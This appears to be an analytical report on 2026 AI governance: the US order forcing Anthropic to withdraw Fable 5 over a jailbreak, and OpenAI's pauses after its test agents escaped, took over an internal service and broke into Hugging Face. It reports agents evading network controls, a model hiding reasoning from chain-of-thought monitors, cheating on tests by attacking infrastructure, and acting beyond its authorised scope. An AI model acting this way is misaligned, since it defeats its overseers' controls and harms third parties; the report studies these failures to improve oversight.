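Senior officials met in the morning. A White House official told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had proof. The rest of the day went roughly as follows, in Eastern time:

- At about 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but gave no details.
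- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to officials in three calls. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and they were not persuaded.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the controls.
- At 9:59 p.m. Fable 5 stopped answering a script that Simon Willison was running to find out when it would go. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log.

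The government issued the order about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic carried it out in under five hours. The two sides disagree about how much chance the company had to avoid the order. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to act voluntarily. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said Amodei refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

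Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

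### How a partial order became a total one

On paper, American citizens and permanent residents could keep using both models. The order covered everyone else, including foreigners living in the United States, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that a control on the model's weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

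A rough nationality check would not have been enough. Suppose a model has 60 million foreign users and the check wrongly clears 1% of them. Then 600,000 foreign users still have access, and giving access to each of them could count as an unlicensed export. Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, so Anthropic had good reason to switch the models off instead.

Finer control over access would have made it possible to exempt particular users, as happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic had approved each organisation using Mythos 5 individually, so Lutnick could exempt a list of named organisations on 26 June. As a result, Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards.

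Anthropic also lacked a filter for the reported technique, and nobody could have trained and tested one in 90 minutes. The company might have sent all programming and security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while it worked on a better fix. That would have annoyed many customers but kept Fable 5 available for everything else. It isn't clear whether either side considered this.

Officials might not have accepted any of these alternatives. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the order was partial only in its wording. A reliable nationality check would still have helped Anthropic, because the company could have obeyed the letter and kept serving Americans until the government found another legal tool.

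### What the evidence showed

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable's classifiers blocked as a precaution.

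If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the reported abilities from attackers, because they could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, and a similar method might have produced something worse. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. By that reasoning, a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model is more worrying than the same gap in a weaker one. Officials seem to have judged the jailbreak by the abilities it might expose, rather than by what it had produced, as Anthropic did.

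Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the ban, saying it hampered legitimate defensive research. That objection is separate from whether Amazon's finding was serious.

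The government has explained its reasons only in general terms. In the letter, Lutnick relied partly on a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress that the decision followed a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review across government departments and said the rules didn't require one.

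### Who could bring the models back

Restoring the models took much longer than stopping them:

- By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington.
- By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement.
- On Thursday 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls and the name of whoever would decide.
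- On Friday 26 June Lutnick exempted listed organisations and their foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only. He also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again.
- On Tuesday 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.
- On Wednesday 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users around the world.

Lutnick had the formal right to restore the model, but he relied on others' judgement. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted more. The heads of various agencies then approved the changes one after another. Restricting the model had taken one signature and no formal review, so, as with a reactor, stopping it was easier than restarting it. But unlike the owner of the Salem plant, Anthropic had no published list of required repairs and tests.

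Lutnick's final letter set conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or if circumstances change. None of the conditions is a measurable safety standard, so another developer couldn't use them to judge whether its own model would pass.

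### The new classifier

The main technical change was a classifier trained on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that specific technique over 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. It has also increased the number of harmless requests that get blocked, especially in routine programming and debugging.

Suppose, for illustration, that users send a million harmless programming requests a day, along with 20 that use the jailbreak. If the new classifier raises the share of harmless requests it blocks from 2% to 3%, another 10,000 of them go to the weaker model each day to stop 20 jailbreak requests, or 500 for each bad one. That would be worthwhile if the bad requests could lead to serious attacks. But according to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, so unless Opus 4.8's safeguards also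 stop these requests, the classifier removes very little danger. Its main benefit may have been to satisfy the officials who had to approve Fable's return.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first fixes, but both could be true, since safeguards can be much better than anyone else's and still have a flaw the government wants fixed. A statement from CAISI would be better evidence than either side's description of its views.

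Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on added ability. With such a scale, officials could still have disputed the score, but they would have had to say which part they disagreed with.

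### Was the order lawful?

Lawyers doubted the order's legal basis. The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology, and people who use Fable 5 never receive its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which the department took that position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill before Congress that would give the department power over remote access. The rule on military intelligence also applies only to named countries, while the order applied worldwide.

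The department could answer that people can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules don't count merely potential access to a technology as releasing it. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face but objects that the letter set no standards.

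No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, which had built Fable 5 into its product, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A government that lifts an order quickly may therefore never have to defend it in court, and can use the same power again.

### Other outside powers

Other public bodies can restrict a model or have it destroyed, and they work under different rules.

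| Power | Trigger | Evidence required | Appeal | Test for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Risk that a foreign military or intelligence service benefits | A finding of "unacceptable risk", with no published method | Licence application, or a narrow challenge in court | None published |
| European Commission, AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of a provider's duties, or a systemic risk | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | EU courts | None stated, but binding promises can close a case |
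| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deletion order | Unfair or deceptive business practices | "Reason to believe" to start a case, proof if the company contests it | Federal appeals court, unless the company settles | The FTC can amend the order, but the model is gone |
| White House accord | None | None | None | None |

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes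 effect, but the Commission can skip this step in an emergency.

The Act is less precise about evidence. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation before it can request measures to reduce a risk. The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition, although withdrawal is the harsher step. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect the Commission to show that a milder measure would not be enough. The power has applied only since 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned, and there is no well-known case of its use.

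The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, has had companies delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed in 2021 to delete face recognition models built from its customers' pictures, after the FTC accused it of misleading them about the technology. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete models connected with a face recognition system that had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters, and accepted a five-year ban on using such systems for surveillance.

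All three companies settled, so no appeal court examined the evidence or the remedy. The models were specialised, and in the first two cases the FTC's concern was how the companies had obtained the data. Deletion makes sense in those cases, because a company that keeps the model keeps the benefit of breaking the law. Deleting a chatbot would be much harsher. If a developer had improperly used one set of conversations among thousands of sources, nobody could reliably remove the influence of those conversations from the weights, so a deletion order would destroy the whole model. An order to stop using the model and store the weights under guard would make it possible to correct a mistake.

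The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives the government no comparable power. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described a voluntary agreement that covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might discover a fault sooner than officials would, but the accord doesn't let anyone order a model withdrawn. It is separate from the review process that followed Trump's June order. Earlier in September, advocacy groups had asked him to publish that process's framework, which ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes as confidential.

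### Should governments have this power?

The best argument for outside authority is that a developer pays for a withdrawal but bears only part of the harm it prevents. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just launched its most important product. It may have been right about the jailbreak, but a company in its position would have argued the same thing if it were wrong. The nuclear regulator's delay in shutting down the Davis-Besse reactor shows the danger of giving such arguments too much weight. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

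Officials can also be wrong, and they don't bear the consequences of their mistakes either. On 12 June they had an alarming report about a model with dangerous abilities, so a short suspension was defensible. Keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks after that without publishing any findings is harder to defend, since Anthropic's engineers were available to answer questions. Makers of medical devices can get a hearing within ten days. Under the same rule, Anthropic could have contested the evidence by 22 June.

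It is unclear whether politics affected the decision. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. One official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be the solution. The controls also applied only to Anthropic, although Jassy had warned about all the companies. Sacks, however, denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, and later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Bessent, who pressed for action against Fable 5, had earlier worked to repair relations with Anthropic.

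This is hard to settle because the process was secret. The letter did not have to include the evidence or the criteria for lifting the order, so an official with a grudge could have sent the same letter as one with a sound reason. Written reasons would protect an honest official as well as the company. Some of the evidence might have to stay secret, because publishing a jailbreak helps people use it, but a judge or a committee of Congress could read it in private.

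The power may also change what companies tell the government. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has ways to limit models if they don't follow the voluntary process. That gives them a reason to cooperate before a release. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research group, warned that the order could make them less open. Events partly support him, since Anthropic had shared Fable 5 with government testers before release and the government still made the company withdraw it three days after release.

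People outside the United States had the least say. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate attack on Europe. It may well have been a response to a real security problem, but the hospitals lost the model either way. Americans could write to their representatives or sue, as Legion did, while a British hospital could only wait for Lutnick to change his mind.

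## OpenAI in 2026: training pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI made its own decisions to pause in 2026, whereas the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. Between July and September, OpenAI shut down a research model, paused training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Most of this followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI already had written rules on who makes such decisions, but they were mainly about releasing models.

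### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Each ability has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

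The framework divides authority among three bodies:

- The *Safety Advisory Group*, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends what to do.
- The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and how much risk to accept.
- The board's *Safety and Security Committee* can review decisions and require reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

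In Fama and Jensen's terms, the chief executive ratifies decisions and the committee monitors them. The advisory group contributes knowledge but has no veto. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't "filibuster". This makes sense when waiting for advice could be dangerous, but the same clause would let an executive release a model before the group had finished its review. A narrower rule could let leadership restrict a model, but not release one, without the group's advice.

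The advisory group tries to recommend measures that disrupt the company as little as possible. Whether a measure can be undone is not a separate criterion, either here or in Basir's rule of choosing the smallest intervention.

The framework contains much less about models already in use. If safeguards seem to be failing, OpenAI promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards. In an urgent case, the advisory group's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The framework doesn't name anyone below the chief executive who may stop a training run, or anyone who must approve its restart.

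### The board committee's power to stop a release

The committee's authority became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions for the change. The committee stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board and can observe the business's board meetings, but isn't a director of the business. On safety and security, the business's directors must consider the company's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests.

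The committee could therefore stop a release that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had approved. This separation is stronger than the framework alone provides, because the committee doesn't owe its position to him. But it still depends on OpenAI's staff for most of its information, and directors who meet occasionally can't decide at night whether to stop a test. Its power to halt is also written for releases, while the trouble in July began before any release.

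### The promised revision

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a coming model called Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and release, but gave no date.

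On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026), which still linked to the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. On 29 October, it revised a separate document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. No revised Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 version is apparently still in force.

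This matters because that version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new, stricter controls. It could continue the rest if writing down those controls was enough to specify a standard. It had also not yet formally found that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged Astra against it within a few weeks, then concluded on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient for release. By contrast, a medical device company with a change control plan has to set its limits before retraining, and the FDA reviews them.

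### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident in August. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure what the models were capable of. They were supposed to have no access to the internet. The main events were:

- On 26 May, agents in training gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. At about that time, one of its teams saw an agent using forbidden access and exchanging messages with other agents through an internal software service.
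- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- Late on 4 July, the service failed under the agents' heavy use. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, and engineers rebuilt it with new protections.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again.
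- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, it realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

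That realisation came 55 days after the internet access on 26 May. Several people had seen part of the problem, but even after the service failed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' messages or understand how much they mattered. Beer's alarm channel, which automatically passes unresolved warnings up, was meant for this situation.

The on-call staff's advice on 27 June is understandable. Agents in a hacking test are expected to act suspiciously, so an alarm was weak evidence that they had gone beyond the test. But stopping a test costs little, since engineers can run it again. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Suppose a few days' delay would have cost $200,000 and prevented a $10 million investigation. Stopping the test would then have been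 worthwhile if the chance of a breakout exceeded 0.2/10, or 2%. Counting Hugging Face's losses would lower that threshold.

### The restart on 7 July

The decision to resume testing resembles the restart at Salem in 1983. OpenAI's engineers had found and blocked some faults, just as Salem's staff had dealt with the pump and the power supply. But OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, without fully understanding what the agents had been doing there. OpenAI's report doesn't name the person who approved resuming the tests.

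A better review would have examined why the agents attacked the service and whether they would try again by another route. Some of the agents that attacked it from 8 July had been trained while messages and internet access were available. If training had taught them to look for such openings, the habit was in the model's weights, and rebuilding the service couldn't remove it. OpenAI doesn't establish that this happened, but the possibility was a reason to test a few agents under close watch before resuming.

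Hugging Face could replace the passwords that the agents had used. But the agents had already downloaded four of its private code repositories and seen a limited amount of internal data, and no later control could undo that.

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the decisions in May and June fell outside their review. The main evidence on those decisions therefore comes from OpenAI, which made them. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that early signals could have led to a faster response.

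### Shutting down the research model

Two models took part in the attack. The main one was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of other models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Stopping every copy took nine days, even though all of them ran on OpenAI's own computers.

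Fortune (2026) describes the model as deactivated, but OpenAI didn't report deleting it. The company moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Keeping the model seems sensible because investigators may still need it and OpenAI can delete it later. Deleting it in July would have destroyed evidence. However, someone could steal the stored model, which has proven hacking ability.

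The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also an OpenAI product, and the incident didn't interrupt the company's services. OpenAI reported that in a later test, using ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced a model's tendency to attack the test's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI could therefore rely on reversible controls for the public service while it stopped the prototype completely. The test result covers only one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of test.

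### What OpenAI stopped and what it needed to restart

| Measure | Evidence behind it | Condition for resuming | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model shut down | Its part in the Hugging Face attack | Separate checks on each use | No announced end |
| Reinforcement learning for models meant for release paused | The attack, and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
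| Largest planned training run held | The same | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | Until 28 August |
| Work on the most capable models paused | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | None published | No announced end |

*Reinforcement learning* is training that rewards a model for good results, and *alignment* means that a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met each condition. It hasn't named who ordered any of these measures or approved a restart, although under the framework the final decisions belonged to Altman or his delegate. The technical report mentions the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee as part of the review of the investigation and repairs, but doesn't say that either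 ordered a pause.

In its plan after the incident, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" when a model misbehaves, including who decides whether to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, inform those affected and approve restoration. This suggests that some of this was unclear to the staff on duty in July.

### The August pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI issued one broad order that stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then checked each piece of work separately before letting it resume.

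The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave engineers time to strengthen the research systems, attack them in tests and extend the monitoring. Some Astra work stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first. That was a good order, because a pause can also stop the research a developer needs to decide when to end the pause. In August, Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

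On 18 August, OpenAI said that before starting its largest planned run, it would use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It started the largest run ten days later. On 1 September it said new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't publish the evidence from the smaller runs or the limits those runs had to meet. Outsiders can't tell whether the run passed a demanding test or OpenAI decided it had waited long enough.

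OpenAI published some evidence about Astra itself. It built a test in which agents faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the announcement doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 100, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Also, the run that OpenAI restarted was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently after more training.

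### A rule for stopping within half an hour

OpenAI's most useful change may be a new rule for responding to alarms. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, before the rule existed, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The NRC gave reactor operators a similar rule after Salem.

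The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses. Suppose monitors check 10,000 runs a week, one of which is dangerous, and wrongly flag 0.2% of the others. Staff would receive about 20 false alarms for each real one. If they could clear 15 of those within half an hour, they would pause the other five harmless runs each week. That would probably be acceptable if engineers could resume a run from where it stopped, but much less acceptable if each pause ruined weeks of training. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it watches.

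When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, the engineers already knew what had happened when they built the monitors, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of escape.

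The monitors also rely partly on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and a rule that begins with an alarm can't help in those cases. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol in ordinary tests, so the company may still be safer overall with Astra.

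### The pause in September

On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. According to Business Today, monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In the spring and summer, OpenAI had needed weeks to understand a similar problem.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models, although it could have blocked the fault and continued, as it had in July. The wider pause is easier to defend than it would have been in June, because this was at least the second time a model had found a way past the company's network controls. Other models running on the same systems may also be able to exploit a fault that one has found.

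The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a safety policy that OpenAI published on 18 November. Work therefore resumed in early October. OpenAI had said that it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it hasn't published a test for that confidence or said who had to be confident.

The same Chinese report describes a new system called the Control Room. It can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, so the remaining delay is in deciding to give the order. It works on the computers that run the models and doesn't depend on each research team's own shutdown method. This should prevent a repeat of July, when OpenAI was still finding versions to shut down nine days after the shutdown began.

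People outside OpenAI had no part in these decisions, and some learned very late that its agents had affected them. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for health statistics on 18 June. Australia's prime minister made this public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The government said no personal information had been accessed. If OpenAI had found and reported the June incident at once, its staff might also have recognised the danger before July.

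### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it announced that it was holding the new model back. The Associated Press reports that the model was much better at completing tasks, but that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and the company had to weigh the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. According to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent with this fault might change files that its user had only asked it to read.

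OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts when it released the GPT-4o update in April 2025. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it can now stop a launch when its researchers object. The two cases differ, though, because by September 2026 OpenAI had tests that measured the fault, a recent hacking incident and the attention of several governments. Nobody yet knows whether it would delay a popular model over a vaguer complaint, with no recent incident and less government attention.

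It also isn't clear who made the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". She may have recommended holding the model back, but under the framework only Altman or his delegate could have made the final decision, unless the board stepped in.

The Associated Press wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the release, while The Irish Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The difference matters less than it would for a model in use, because OpenAI can cancel the October release and still retrain the same base model and release the result under another name.

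### Why a cancelled launch is easier to reverse

Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users who depended on it. Customers could continue to use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI didn't have to move anyone to another model, warn programmers or keep an old version running.

Suppose a new model would be worth 1 unit a day more to users than the present one, and correcting a fault in it takes 30 days. If the developer holds the model back until the fault is corrected, users lose 30 units. If the developer releases it and later withdraws it for the same repair, users still lose 30 units while they wait, and they also have to move their work back to the old model and then to the corrected one. If they lose 20 units with each move, their total loss is 70 units, plus whatever harm the fault did while the model was in use.

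A developer therefore needs less evidence to hold back a launch than to withdraw a model, and it should be more willing to let researchers ask for a delay. But during a delay, users, who could include people defending computers against attack, go without a better model, and the developer loses sales. Those losses grow each month, so somebody still has to set a date for reviewing the decision.

A model held back from release can still do harm from inside the company. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face had no public users. OpenAI had already met a milder form of this problem with a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw failures during internal use that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring from those failures, and restored limited access. It went further with Astra,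 requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. In a September policy statement, OpenAI called this step mandatory and promised to slow or stop work on any system it couldn't adequately safeguard.

### Safety cases

By November, OpenAI was introducing *safety cases* into its development process. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and offshore oil operators have long prepared them for regulators. IT之家 reports that OpenAI will require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and expects this to slow its releases.

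A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it does, and that staff can stop it before it causes harm. Engineers would have to support each claim with tests. On 20 September the first claim would have been false and the second true, which is a good reason not to rest the whole argument on one control.

The numbers in such an argument need care. Suppose each of the three controls fails in one attempt out of ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one attempt out of 1,000. But agents can be very persistent, and over 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one complete failure is

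1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The risk is higher still if one weakness can disable two controls at once. OpenAI's technical report recommends overlapping, independent controls for this reason. A reviewer would need to check how well each control works and what weaknesses the controls share.

A safety case could correct the main weakness in OpenAI's August decisions. The company would write down in advance what evidence would justify restarting a large run. Its staff could then compare the results with that standard, and it would be harder to lower the standard just because a pause had become expensive. Anthropic, which also paused some of its training that summer, could do the same.

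Someone has to judge whether a safety case is good enough. At a nuclear plant, the operator writes the case and a regulator can reject it. Under OpenAI's current framework, its staff would write the case, an advisory group appointed by leadership would review it, and the chief executive would decide. In that process, only the board committee can overrule him, so it would need to see the full case, including any researchers' objections, before the training run began.

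## Anthropic in 2026: a rewritten policy and a delayed model

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models under certain conditions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Between July and November of that year, it still halted tests, delayed a training run and held back new models.

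### Who decides under the policy

The *Responsible Scaling Officer* is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to go ahead. The board of directors approved changes to the policy after consulting the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and its founders meant it to eventually choose a majority.

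Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes the company's governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals, the officer has since taken on at least one more task, which is to sign off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run. This is a form of ratification, but the officer works for the company that wants the run.

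Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an outside review of its risk reports and must approve its choice of reviewers. In Fama and Jensen's terms this is monitoring. None of these powers lets the trustees stop a training run or a release, whereas OpenAI's board committee can stop a release. The Trust's influence over the board is stronger but slower, because directors would have to overrule or replace the chief executive. Some critics also doubt that directors chosen by the trustees would behave differently, because they face the same commercial pressure as the rest of the board. That pressure probably grew on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

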